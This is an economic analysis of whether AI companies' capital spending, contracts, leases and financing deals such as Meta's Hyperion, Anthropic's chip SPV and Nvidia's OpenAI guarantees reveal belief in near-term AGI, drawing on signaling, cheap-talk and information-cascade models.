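A company in the top row expects nothing more from AI than it already has, while one in the bottom row thinks there is a small chance of something like AGI within a year. An outsider who sees only their capital stocks can't tell them apart, so the identification problem remains even if we assume that companies maximise value.

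### From $667 billion a year to AGI

*The biggest bet in history*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same data to argue that the hyperscalers "really believe in AGI soon". It starts with the profit that the equipment has to bring in. Of the $2.45 trillion in purchases from 2024 to 2027, the author calculates that about $1.67 trillion will be left after depreciation. With the paper's rates, the required profit is

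(0.15 + 0.25) × $1.67 trillion ≈ $667 billion a year

after running costs but before depreciation. About $417 billion of this covers the equipment's loss of value, and $250 billion goes to shareholders. With a required return of 8% and depreciation of 15%, the author gets $480 to $500 billion instead.

The post describes the whole $2.5 trillion as committed, although $1.09 trillion of it is the paper's estimate for 2027. The calculation is otherwise sound, though its result may be too low. Depreciating each year's purchases separately gives a stock of $2.2 trillion, which would have to earn about $865 billion.

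But not all of the $667 billion has to come from new business. The $1.67 trillion is the model's optimal capital stock after the first boom, and it includes the capital behind the businesses the companies already had in 2022. By the same formula, that earlier capital had to earn $248 billion a year, which leaves about $420 billion for the expansion to earn. The $667 billion is very close to the $680 billion that AI capital earns in the moderate scenario, where no further boom arrives. So in the model the post relies on, the required profit is what the companies would earn if AI gave the economy a lift similar to that of the 1990s.

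The post links this profit to AGI through the salaries that AI would save its customers. It assumes that AI companies keep a third of these savings, so $667 billion of profit requires about $2 trillion of savings. American software engineers earn only about $450 billion a year in total, so replacing all of them wouldn't be nearly enough. The post estimates that AI could help with work that earns $8.5 trillion a year, or 59% of US wages. The required savings are about 24% of that $8.5 trillion.

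A saving of 24% on 59% of wages would be a huge change, but it doesn't require AGI. Software that let these workers do the same work in three quarters of the time would roughly achieve it, with people still doing most of the work. The $2 trillion is only about 6% of US GDP. It is also more than the companies need from American employers, because they sell to the rest of the world too and earn money from advertising and from cloud services that don't replace anybody. But it is optimistic to assume that the companies would keep a third of the savings. By one estimate, innovators have historically kept about 2% of the value they create, and if the companies kept a smaller share, AI would have to save much more.

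The post needs another premise to rule out this kind of ordinary success. It claims that there is "no comfortable middle world", because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about eight months behind the best models and sell for a twentieth of the price. It describes three possible outcomes: AGI arrives while the leading companies stay ahead, governments ban open-weight models, or competition destroys the profits. But, as the post says, a ban would let the companies earn their money without AGI. And if open-weight models catch up, the profits disappear "no matter how good AI gets", so a belief in AGI wouldn't be enough to justify the spending either.

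Competition between models would probably hurt the hyperscalers less than the post suggests. It would hurt companies that sell access to their own models, including Alphabet. But open-weight models run on servers too, and the hyperscalers rent out servers. If cheap models led people to use far more AI, demand for data centers could grow even as model prices fell.

The post ends by inferring what the executives believe from what would be profitable. It argues that the people doing the financial calculations at these companies already know all this, so they probably believe in AGI. That holds only if they accept the same three outcomes and put the companies' long-run value first. The post briefly mentions another possibility, that they all know somebody will lose and each hopes it will be somebody else. It also doesn't follow that they expect AGI soon, because the four-year deadline set by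 depreciation applies to revenue, not AGI.

At least some evidence suggests that ordinary cloud business could supply much of the profit. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. At 48% a year, a business reaches 2.7 times its size in about two and a half years. Amazon told investors that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of its older services, such as storage and networking. None of this guarantees the profit, since revenue can grow while margins shrink, and growth in Google's search business slowed to 12% in the same quarter. Some of the cloud demand also comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have signed up for several gigawatts of Amazon's chips between them and may well be counting on AGI. But a supplier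 that doesn't expect AGI can still build for customers who do, as long as it trusts them to pay.

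## When is spending a costly signal, and when is it cheap talk?

Economists call an action a costly signal if it reveals a belief because only someone who holds that belief would benefit from the action. If every cloud company would buy the same data center whatever its leaders thought about AGI, an outsider can't infer their views from the purchase any more than from an interview, even if the data center cost billions of dollars.

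Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when this happens by modeling employers who can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, perhaps because they find studying easier.

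Suppose employers pay an extra 1 to workers with 1.5 units of education. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to get that education, so it isn't worth it, but a more productive worker spends only 0.75 and gets it. Employers can then identify the more productive workers by their education, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was.

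Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups, so workers who meet a requirement of 1.9 units are no more productive than workers who meet a requirement of 1.1. The same could happen with capex. If investors come to expect a serious AI company to spend $150 billion a year instead of $100 billion, companies that believe in AI may spend more without becoming more confident.

### When a data center separates believers from skeptics

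The earlier investment costs 100 and returns 400 if it succeeds or 20 if it fails. Suppose success means that AGI arrives while the equipment is still useful. One company, the believer, thinks this has a 50% chance of happening, and another, the skeptic, thinks it has a 10% chance. The believer expects to gain 0.5 × 300 − 0.5 × 80 = 110, and the skeptic expects to lose 42.

Now suppose that ordinary cloud customers would fill the data center if AGI didn't arrive, so that it returns 110 instead of 20.

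| Return without AGI | Believer's expected gain | Skeptic's expected gain | Who builds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 110 | −42 | Only the believer |
| 110 | 155 | 39 | Both |

In the bottom row, the believer expects to earn four times as much as the skeptic, but an outsider sees only that both build. A second data center might reveal more. If the first already serves all ordinary customers, the second would return only 20 without AGI, and the skeptic wouldn't want it. So the informative part of capex is the part beyond what ordinary demand can support.

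Even the top row depends on how much the skeptic would gain by passing for a believer. If investors would add 30 to the value of a company that builds, the skeptic still stays out, because it expects to lose 42 on the data center. If they would add 60, the skeptic builds too, so spending is least informative when investors would reward it most.

Microsoft's account of its own spending fits the bottom row. On its July 2026 earnings call, the company said it was expanding "in response to accelerating demand" and that annual revenue at Azure had passed $100 billion. Its signed contracts, which at the end of June represented $684 billion of revenue still to come, are better evidence of demand than a remark on a call. A company with that much revenue under contract has good reason to build even if its leaders doubt that AGI is near.

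### How much can talk reveal?

Premise 1 of the argument from spending is that what executives say is weak evidence because it costs them little. But cheap talk can carry some information if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They show that the sender can credibly report only a range that contains the truth, and that talk becomes less informative as their interests diverge.

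Suppose an executive privately knows the chance that an AI project will succeed, and investors initially consider every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. The executive wants their estimate to be 10 percentage points too high. An exact number wouldn't be credible, because if the chance were 40%, the executive would say 50%. Once investors learned to subtract 10 points, the executive would add more.

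The words "low" and "high" can still be credible if investors take them to mean below and above 30%. Investors then estimate 15% when they hear "low" and 65% when they hear "high". An executive whose own estimate is 20% wants investors to estimate 30%. Since 15% is closer to 30% than 65% is, the executive does best by honestly saying "low". An executive whose own estimate is exactly 30% wants investors to estimate 40%, which is halfway between 15% and 65%, so executives switch from "low" to "high" at 30%.

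If the executive wanted to inflate the estimate by only 2 points, they could credibly place it in one of five ranges. If they wanted to inflate it by 25 points or more, investors would learn nothing from what they said. An executive who calls AGI likely may therefore be giving investors some information, but a specific date is probably too precise to be credible.

*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) points out that people communicate through several channels, and that misreporting is costly in some of them. An executive can speculate about AGI on a podcast with little risk, but a false statement about signed contracts in a securities filing can lead to a lawsuit.

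### The audiences for an announcement

An executive's interests diverge more from some listeners' interests than from others'. An announcement about AI spending usually has at least five audiences, and the executive could have reasons to mislead each of them in either direction.

| Audience | Reason to exaggerate | Reason to play down |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Raise the share price or attract funding | Calm worries about cash flow |
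| Recruits | Attract researchers who want computing power | Reassure researchers who worry about an AI race |
| Suppliers | Get priority for chips, land and electricity | Avoid paying higher prices |
| Rivals | Discourage them from building | Avoid provoking them or revealing plans |
| Governments | Win permits and political support | Avoid regulation and complaints about power use |

Investors' reactions to spending vary a lot. The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026) reports that Microsoft's shares rose 9% in after-hours trading when it announced the leases, though it also announced strong earnings. Three months later, Meta's shares fell when it announced its latest capex plan and negative cash flow (Herrera, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, 2026). Recruits may be easier to impress. In a quarterly report, Microsoft lists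 "scale in resources" among the things it offers to attract employees.

A company can also exaggerate its growth prospects and play down the dangers of its technology at the same time. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before its planned sale of shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the prospectus plays down the dangers of AI and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Yet he also interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Investors may well want to hear about the growth and not the danger, so the wording is a poor guide to how Anthropic's leaders weigh the two.

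A public announcement reaches a company's rivals and shareholders at the same time, so inflating its plans to scare rivals could also alarm shareholders. That risk gives the company some reason to be accurate, a reason it doesn't have when it makes a private promise to one supplier.

### What it costs to walk away

Companies use the word "commitment" for everything from spending they hope to do to debt they must repay. It is more useful to compare commitments by what the company would lose by backing out. The order below is approximate because contracts differ.

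| Commitment | Cost of backing out |
|---|---|
| Forecast about AI | Some embarrassment |
| Capex guidance | Credibility with investors, and legal risk if it was knowingly misleading |
| Letter of intent | Preparation costs and goodwill, since most of its terms usually don't bind anyone |
| Signed lease that has not begun | The rent, minus whatever a new tenant would pay |
| Take-or-pay contract | The minimum payment, which the buyer owes even if it uses nothing |
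| Cash already spent | Everything except the resale value |

An exit clause can make even a huge contract close to cheap talk. In May 2026, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total. According to inter.capital, an investment site, either side could leave with 90 days' notice. That left Anthropic committed to only about $3.75 billion at any one time, or 8% of the maximum.

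Anthropic's contracts with the large cloud companies are much firmer. It had been unclear whether AI developers' announced commitments were minimum payments or upper limits, but Anthropic's prospectus answers this for several of the commitments, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. According to an amended version, Anthropic owes Microsoft a minimum of $44.9 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Google $121.3 billion, even if it leaves the capacity unused, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The payments are due only as the cloud companies deliver that capacity.

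The total of $276 billion is about eight and a half years of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's customers can often leave at short notice. A company that expected its revenue to level off would be reckless to sign such contracts, so they are a costly signal that Anthropic expects rapid growth, to the extent that it would bear the losses itself. They are a much weaker signal that it expects AGI. Kahn reports that revenue had grown by 1,300% in a year, and a company growing that fast might sign because it expects more growth from the products it already sells.

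### Promises that capex leaves out

Microsoft rents many of its data centers and often signs the lease years before the building is ready. Until the lease begins, the future rent counts neither as capex nor as debt, but Microsoft discloses the total in a note to its accounts. That total more than doubled in the nine months to March 2026, to $196.6 billion, and reached $329.1 billion by the end of June.

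The increase in those last three months was $132 billion, more than the $116 billion of capex Microsoft reported for the whole fiscal year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the leases run for up to 20 years and some depend on conditions that may not be met. Still, capex alone leaves out one of the company's largest promises.

Microsoft's long leases last much longer than its commercial contracts, which it says average about 2.3 years. Its leaders must therefore expect demand to last well beyond their current contracts, or expect to find other tenants.

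Accounting can also change capex even when beliefs stay the same. In July 2026, Microsoft extended the estimated useful life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (PYMNTS, 2026) presents this as a way to reduce the buildout's reported cost, since a longer life spreads the cost over more years.

The change affects leases too. Under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of an asset's useful life, commonly 75% or more, is a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in its capex. Other leases are usually operating leases, which it leaves out. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so assuming a longer life can turn a finance lease into an operating lease. BTW Media, a technology site, reports that this reclassification lowered Microsoft's capex forecast for calendar 2026 from about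 $190 billion to $175 billion, while management said its underlying investment plans hadn't changed. An outsider who tracked only capex might have mistaken the drop for a loss of confidence.

### Guidance compared with actual spending

Capex guidance is easy to check because companies report what they spent soon afterward. The table compares the guidance Meta and Alphabet gave in their earnings announcements at the start of each year with what followed. Alphabet gave no figure for 2024.

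| Company and year | Guidance at the start of the year, $ billions | Later figure, $ billions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | 30–37 | 39 |
| Meta, 2025 | 60–65 | 72 |
| Alphabet, 2025 | 75 | 91 |
| Meta, 2026 | 115–135 | 135–145 (October plan) |
| Alphabet, 2026 | 175–185 | 195–205 (October plan) |

Microsoft doesn't give annual capex guidance in its filings, but it also underestimated its spending. Zacks, an investment research firm, reported that Microsoft first expected capex to grow more slowly in the fiscal year to June 2026 than in the year before, then reversed that forecast. In October 2025, its finance chief, Amy Hood, admitted that the company was behind on capacity and said "We do need to spend", according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyzes the company. Capex grew by almost 80% that fiscal year, up from less than 50% the year before.

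These companies spent more than their capex guidance every time. If they had been exaggerating their plans to impress investors, their spending should have fallen short. They may have been deliberately cautious, or demand and equipment prices may have been higher than they expected. The figures don't show which, but they suggest that the guidance is more than empty talk.

Reputation probably makes the hyperscalers' statements about capex more credible. Spence limited his model to people who appear in a market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, whereas the hyperscalers face the same investors every quarter. But a good record on capex doesn't make an executive's AGI forecast reliable, because executives largely control what their company spends and investors can check it within a year, neither of which is true of AGI.

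### Spending to deter rivals

A company might also announce a data center to discourage its rivals from building one. Suppose a market has room for one large data center. A company that builds alone earns 50, but if two companies build, each loses 10. Company A announces its plan first, and company B has to decide whether to believe it.

If A can cancel for free, B should build anyway, because A would rather cancel and lose nothing than compete and lose 10. But if A has signed contracts that would cost 30 to cancel, it would go ahead even if B built, because losing 10 is better than losing 30. B can work this out, so it stays away. A cancellation fee of 5 wouldn't deter B, because A would rather pay it than compete. The announcement deters B only if backing out would cost A more than competing.

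This makes it harder to infer belief in AGI from hard-to-reverse spending. A signed the contracts to convince B that A would build, and would have signed them whether the 50 came from AGI or from storing people's photos. A company could have this motive whether it was skeptical of AGI or believed in it.

It's hard to know how much AI spending is meant to deter competitors. The hyperscalers haven't deterred each other, since capex rose at all five in 2026. They may have discouraged smaller companies, but nobody can count the data centers that those companies decided not to build. Microsoft's leases don't look designed for deterrence. According to BTW Media, the company hasn't disclosed their locations or how much power they will provide, and a rival would need to know both to decide where not to build.

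## Who loses the money if demand for AI falls short?

An investment is evidence about the beliefs of whoever would lose money if it failed. Premise 2 of the argument from spending assumes that this is the company that does the building, which is only partly true for a growing share of AI spending. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expected the hyperscalers' additional computing needs to cost roughly $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with outside investors funding more than half.

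Take the investment that costs 100 and returns either 400 or 20, and suppose that lenders supply 60 of the 100. The loan is non-recourse, which means that the lenders can take the equipment if the company doesn't repay, but have no claim on its other assets. Ignoring interest, the company still gains 300 if the investment succeeds. If it fails, the lenders take the equipment and the company loses only the 40 it put in. The investment is now worth making when

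300*p* > 40(1 − *p*), or *p* > 40/340 ≈ 12%

Borrowing has cut the company's threshold belief from 21% to 12%, although the project and its odds are the same as before.

The rest of the possible loss has moved to the lenders, who would recover only 20 of their 60 if demand fell short. They get no share of the 300, so they have to be much more confident of success than the company. If they charge 10 in interest, they gain 10 if the investment succeeds and lose 40 if it fails, so the loan makes sense only if they think success is at least 80% likely.

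A guarantee shifts the lenders' loss to whoever provides it. If the company promises to repay the lenders even if demand falls short, it risks losing its own 40 plus the 40 the lenders would otherwise lose, and its threshold goes back up to 21%. If the equipment's supplier makes the promise instead, the company's threshold stays at 12%, and the lenders only need to trust the supplier. Guarantees like these are central to some of the largest AI deals.

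### Meta's Hyperion data center

Meta originally owned all of Hyperion, a 2-gigawatt data center. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that Meta sold 80% of the equity to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, uses special purpose vehicles (SPVs), which are companies created for one transaction to hold its assets and debts separately from the sponsor's. In October 2025, Beignet borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the project's $30 billion cost.

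The bondholders' money pays for construction. From 2029, Meta will be the only tenant, and its rent will repay the bondholders by 2049. But Meta has five four-year leases rather than one 20-year lease, and at each renewal it can give up some or all of the campus.

Meta could lose much more than its remaining 20% of the equity, which is worth about $0.6 billion at the price Blue Owl paid. The contract contains a residual value guarantee, a tenant's promise to cover the shortfall if a leased asset sells for less than an agreed minimum. If the minimum were $24 billion in 2033 (an invented figure) and Meta left during a slump in which the campus sold for $9 billion, Meta would owe $15 billion. The bondholders depend mainly on Meta's ability to pay, and Standard & Poor's rated their bonds just one notch below Meta's own.

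Meta also has to fill the buildings with computers. Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimates for a typical AI campus imply about $26 billion for 2 gigawatts of buildings and power supply, and another $56 billion for the equipment inside. The $30 billion therefore probably excludes most of the equipment, which hyperscalers usually buy with their own money. If demand for AI fell short, Meta would bear most of the loss on Hyperion, much as if it had built the whole campus itself.

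Meta pays extra for this arrangement. The bonds yield 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on ordinary bonds, which adds more than $5 billion in interest over their life. In return, Meta keeps both the future leases and the guarantee off its balance sheet, although it will certainly have to pay under one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that looking like a software company, rather than an owner of heavy infrastructure, adds far more than $5 billion to Meta's market value. He doesn't estimate the gain, and investors who know about the deal can add the debt back themselves. Part of the $5 billion presumably pays for the right to leave early.

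### Anthropic's chips

Anthropic's chip financing puts more of the risk on outsiders. According to Epoch AI, funds managed by Apollo, along with Blackstone and several banks, committed to lend $34.5 billion to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. The SPV leases the chips to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the rent.

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale. The proceeds go first to the senior lenders, who are providing $30 billion, and Broadcom covers any shortfall up to a reported $29 billion. The junior lenders, who are providing $4.5 billion, get only what is left. The table shows how much each party would lose if Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding. The actual debt should be smaller at any time, because the lenders provide the money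 in about 16 stages and Anthropic's rent gradually repays it.

| Chips sell for, $ billions | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 29 | 1 |

The interest rates reflect how lenders price this risk. Most of the senior debt pays 5.75%, and the junior debt pays 8.5%. Epoch AI treats the 2.75-percentage-point gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the senior lenders are also repaid first.

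The gap also gives a rough idea of how likely the junior lenders think a default is. To break even compared with the senior lenders, they need

2.75% ≈ yearly chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default

If lenders would lose everything in a default, this works out to a 2.75% chance of default each year, or about 13% over five years. If they would lose half, the chance is about 25% over five years. Their true estimates are probably lower, because lenders also want compensation for uncertainty and for holding a loan that is hard to sell.

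The buildings for Anthropic's chips have similar financing. Project companies at five sites have raised about $15.2 billion of debt, which they plan to repay with rent from Fluidstack, a company that supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, lenders still receive 7.75% interest, and Epoch AI suggests they worry about construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

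Anthropic's shareholders could also lose a lot. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026). But a slump bad enough to stop Anthropic from paying rent on its chips would wipe out most of that value even if the company had never leased them. The lease matters more in a milder slump, when Anthropic would survive but have to keep paying for chips it didn't need.

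### Nvidia and OpenAI

In September 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the chip company Nvidia announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia (2025) said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed", with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026.

Nvidia and OpenAI said they would settle the details of their $100 billion deal within weeks, but they didn't. In November 2025, Nvidia warned in a quarterly filing that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" (Newsio, 2025). Its finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed in December that the deal was still a letter of intent (Fortune, 2025). By February 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was telling reporters that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks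 From $100B to $30B* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia ended up with a $30 billion stake.

Nvidia then took on a different kind of risk in August 2026, when it agreed to support the financing of a data center campus in Ohio. The developer SB Energy will build the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. According to Nvidia (2026), the first phase covers 4.25 gigawatts, and the campus will host only Nvidia's systems. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia's guarantee is worth up to $105 billion, down from the roughly $250 billion it had considered.

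Nvidia's guarantee covers the value of the buildings rather than OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy's side first tries to find another tenant or a buyer, according to The State of AI, a site that covers the industry. If that brings in less than a guaranteed minimum, Nvidia pays the difference. If another tenant takes the campus on similar terms, Nvidia may owe almost nothing.

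By late October 2026, Nvidia's guarantees to all its partners were capped at $118 billion, and it had paid nothing under them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Its exposure grows only as construction proceeds. Nvidia could probably afford even the maximum, since it reported a profit of $65.3 billion for the three months to October alone. But its profits would probably be much lower if OpenAI couldn't pay its rent.

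### When a supplier pays its own customers

Nvidia's deals with OpenAI are examples of circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys from the supplier. Suppose a chip company sells $100 worth of chips to customers who pay with their own money. It then invests $20 in a startup, which spends all of it on the company's chips. Sales rise to $120, but only $100 of that is customers' own money.

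Nvidia's accounts suggest how large this effect could be. In the six months to July 2026, its revenue was $177.8 billion, up 96% from a year earlier, according to Nvidia's quarterly report (2026). It spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the same period, up from $1.2 billion. If all of that money had immediately returned to Nvidia as chip orders, the rest of its revenue would have grown by 51%, compared with 96% for the total.

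This assumption is extreme, because startups also have to pay salaries and not every company Nvidia invests in buys its chips. But a startup with Nvidia's backing may find it easier to borrow from others and buy even more chips, and the subtraction doesn't include those purchases. It also doesn't account for customers taking longer to pay. The amount customers owe Nvidia rose from $38.5 billion to $63.1 billion in six months. Tunguz (2026), an investor, calculates that the average bill now takes 60 days to collect instead of 45, and sees this as another way for Nvidia to fund its buyers. Still, even 51% growth would mean a lot of demand from outside the loop.

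Circular financing also makes it harder to infer what the supplier believes. Under the 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia would invest an average of $10 billion in OpenAI per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the hardware for a gigawatt costs about $40 billion. Suppose Nvidia received only half of that. With its gross margin of about 75%, it would have $15 billion left after production costs. It could invest $10 billion in OpenAI and still be $5 billion ahead if the shares became worthless. In effect, OpenAI would be paying for some of its chips with shares, and Nvidia could accept them even if it thought OpenAI was very unlikely to succeed.

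The Ohio guarantee is a bigger risk, at up to $25 billion per gigawatt. On the same assumptions, Nvidia gains $15 billion per gigawatt if OpenAI keeps paying. It loses $10 billion per gigawatt if OpenAI defaults after buying one generation of chips and the campus is worthless. Nvidia therefore breaks even on average if OpenAI has about a 40% chance of continuing to pay. That threshold is much lower if Nvidia expects other companies to want the campus.

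These calculations assume that Nvidia wouldn't have sold the chips without the deal. If chips are so scarce that another customer would have bought them, Nvidia would have made the profit anyway and needs another reason to invest in OpenAI or guarantee its campus. It might, for example, want to keep OpenAI from switching to a rival's chips.

Suppliers commonly finance their customers. Carmakers lend money to their buyers, and the sales are real because the buyers repay the loans from their wages. Sales to AI companies are real in the same way if those companies can pay their suppliers with money from their own users. Anthropic's fast-growing revenue suggests that it can pay for much of its computing power this way. Grogan reports that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by early 2026. That is only about 7% of the minimum of $110 billion that Anthropic has since agreed to pay Amazon,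 so most of the money has to come from customers or other investors.

A deal looks less like ordinary vendor finance when the supplier agrees to buy what its customer can't sell. In a $6.3 billion deal in September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to anyone else. Grogan also worries that an investor who sells computing power has little reason to stop a startup from wasting it. That seems right, but Anthropic has many other shareholders who don't profit from its cloud bills.

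### Does outside finance spread the risk?

The best argument for these deals is that the risk goes to the companies most able to judge and bear it. Anthropic has a short financial history, so cautious lenders would charge it high interest or refuse to lend. Broadcom knows the chips better than a bank does and has other sources of income. Broadcom's promise lets Anthropic get computing power much sooner than it could by saving up for it. Kress defended Nvidia's investments in its partners as low-risk and high-reward, according to Fortune (2026).

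The main problem is that the losses are likely to arrive together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Anthropic defaults and a 10% chance that used chips sell for less than the debt. If these events are independent, there is only a 1% chance that Broadcom has to pay. If a slump in AI demand would cause both, the chance is closer to 10%, and Broadcom's own chip sales would be falling at the same time. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, makes this point in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* He compares Broadcom to the bond insurers before the 2008 financial crisis, whose guarantees were weakest when lenders needed them. The State of AI similarly argues that if OpenAI becomes insolvent, there may not be many other tenants for a campus the size of the one in Ohio.

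Outsiders also have trouble telling how much risk there is. Morgan Stanley analysts quoted in Semafor's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion backstop for OpenAI data center* (2026) think it is "increasingly difficult" for investors to assess companies' total potential leverage. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the credit rating agency Moody's found that the hyperscalers had about $970 billion in lease commitments, with $660 billion of that off their balance sheets.

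Hepp has tried to map the debt behind AI infrastructure:

| Type of debt | Approximate amount, $ billions |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | 520 |
| Finance for particular data centers and projects | 250 |
| Private credit | 200 |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | 60 |
| Specialist computing companies' loans, secured by chips and other assets | 35 |

These add up to about $1.1 trillion, although the private credit figure is his own estimate and he leaves out leases that haven't started. Almost half of the total is ordinary hyperscaler bonds. Holders of Alphabet's bonds can expect repayment from its advertising profits even if its AI investments fail, so Alphabet's shareholders bear most of the risk.

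Hepp's stress test of the whole sector gives a similar result. He estimates that in a severe downturn, lenders would lose $60 billion to $140 billion, while AI-related shares would lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value. He presents the figure for shares as an illustration, not a forecast. The two losses also aren't directly comparable, because much of the shares' value comes from past price rises rather than money invested in data centers. But the difference is so large that shareholders would clearly bear most of the loss.

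Among lenders, private credit funds would take the first losses, which would pass mainly to the pension plans and endowments that invest in them. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), Hepp's working paper, warns that these investors may look diversified because they own technology shares, infrastructure and private credit, even though much of what they own depends on the same demand for AI computing. A pension plan can therefore bear some of the risk even if nobody there has formed an opinion about AI.

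### Whose beliefs do the deals reveal?

The table shows who would bear most of the loss in each deal and what they need to expect for the deal to make sense.

| Deal | Who bears the loss | What they need to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | Meta | It will need the campus in the 2030s, or someone else will |
| Anthropic's chips, junior debt | The junior lenders | Anthropic will probably pay its rent for five years |
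| Anthropic's chips, senior debt | Mostly Broadcom | Anthropic will pay, or used chips will hold their value |
| Nvidia's $30 billion stake | Nvidia | The shares and any extra chip sales will together be worth the price |
| Ohio campus | Nvidia, up to its ceiling | OpenAI will pay, or another tenant will want the campus |

Hyperion is the clearest evidence of what a hyperscaler's leaders believe, because Meta kept most of the risk. But Meta may have built it for advertising and ordinary AI products. The bondholders' $27 billion mostly shows that they trust Meta to repay them.

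Lenders' beliefs about AGI are especially hard to infer. Anthropic's junior lenders earn the same 8.5% a year whether it builds AGI or just keeps paying the rent. Nvidia's stake in OpenAI is more likely to reflect a belief in AGI, because it could become far more valuable if OpenAI built it. But Nvidia's profit on chips could be reason enough to invest.

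## Are the companies acting on their own information or copying each other?

Even a company that bears its own losses may be relying on somebody else's judgment. Premise 4 of the argument from spending assumes that each company acts on its own view of AI, which would make the five hyperscalers' budgets five separate pieces of evidence. But if four of the companies are following the fifth, their budgets add very little evidence, however large they are.

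The budgets move together. All five companies raised theirs in early 2026, as Wallace (2026) reported for the property site CoStar. Amazon then planned to spend $200 billion and Oracle was aiming for $50 billion, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* (2026). Both figures have since gone up.

### Information cascades

In an information cascade, each decision maker rationally copies earlier ones and ignores their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that a few early decisions can be enough to start one.

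Suppose five companies decide in turn whether to build AI data centers, which are equally likely to make or lose money. Each company does private research that gives the right answer 60% of the time. It also sees the earlier companies' decisions, but not their research results. It builds if it thinks success is more likely than failure, and tosses a coin if the odds are even.

Company 1 has only its own research to go on, so if it builds, everyone knows that its research was favorable. Company 2 builds if its research is favorable too. If its research is unfavorable, the two findings cancel out and it tosses a coin.

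Now suppose companies 1 and 2 have both built. The chance of this was 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 48% if data centers will make money, and 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 28% if they will lose money. Before looking at its own research, company 3 therefore puts the chance of success at 48/(48 + 28), or 63%. Unfavorable research would lower this only to 53%, so company 3 builds either way. Company 4 can work this out, so it learns nothing from company 3's choice. It is in the same position as company 3 and builds too, and so does company 5.

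| | Each company follows its own research | Companies see earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five build if data centers will make money | 8% | 48% |
| Chance that all five build if data centers will lose money | 1% | 28% |
| Outsider's estimate of success after all five build | 88% | 63% |

An outsider who sees all five companies build should be no more confident than after seeing the first two build. One favorable finding multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. The five decisions together multiply them by only 1.7, about as much as 1.3 independent findings would.

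If company 1 were slightly better informed than the rest, with research that is right 61% of the time, company 2 would follow company 1 even if its own research was unfavorable. The five decisions would then reflect only company 1's research. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), mentions an old remedy. According to the Talmud, judges on the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior judges couldn't simply follow the senior ones.

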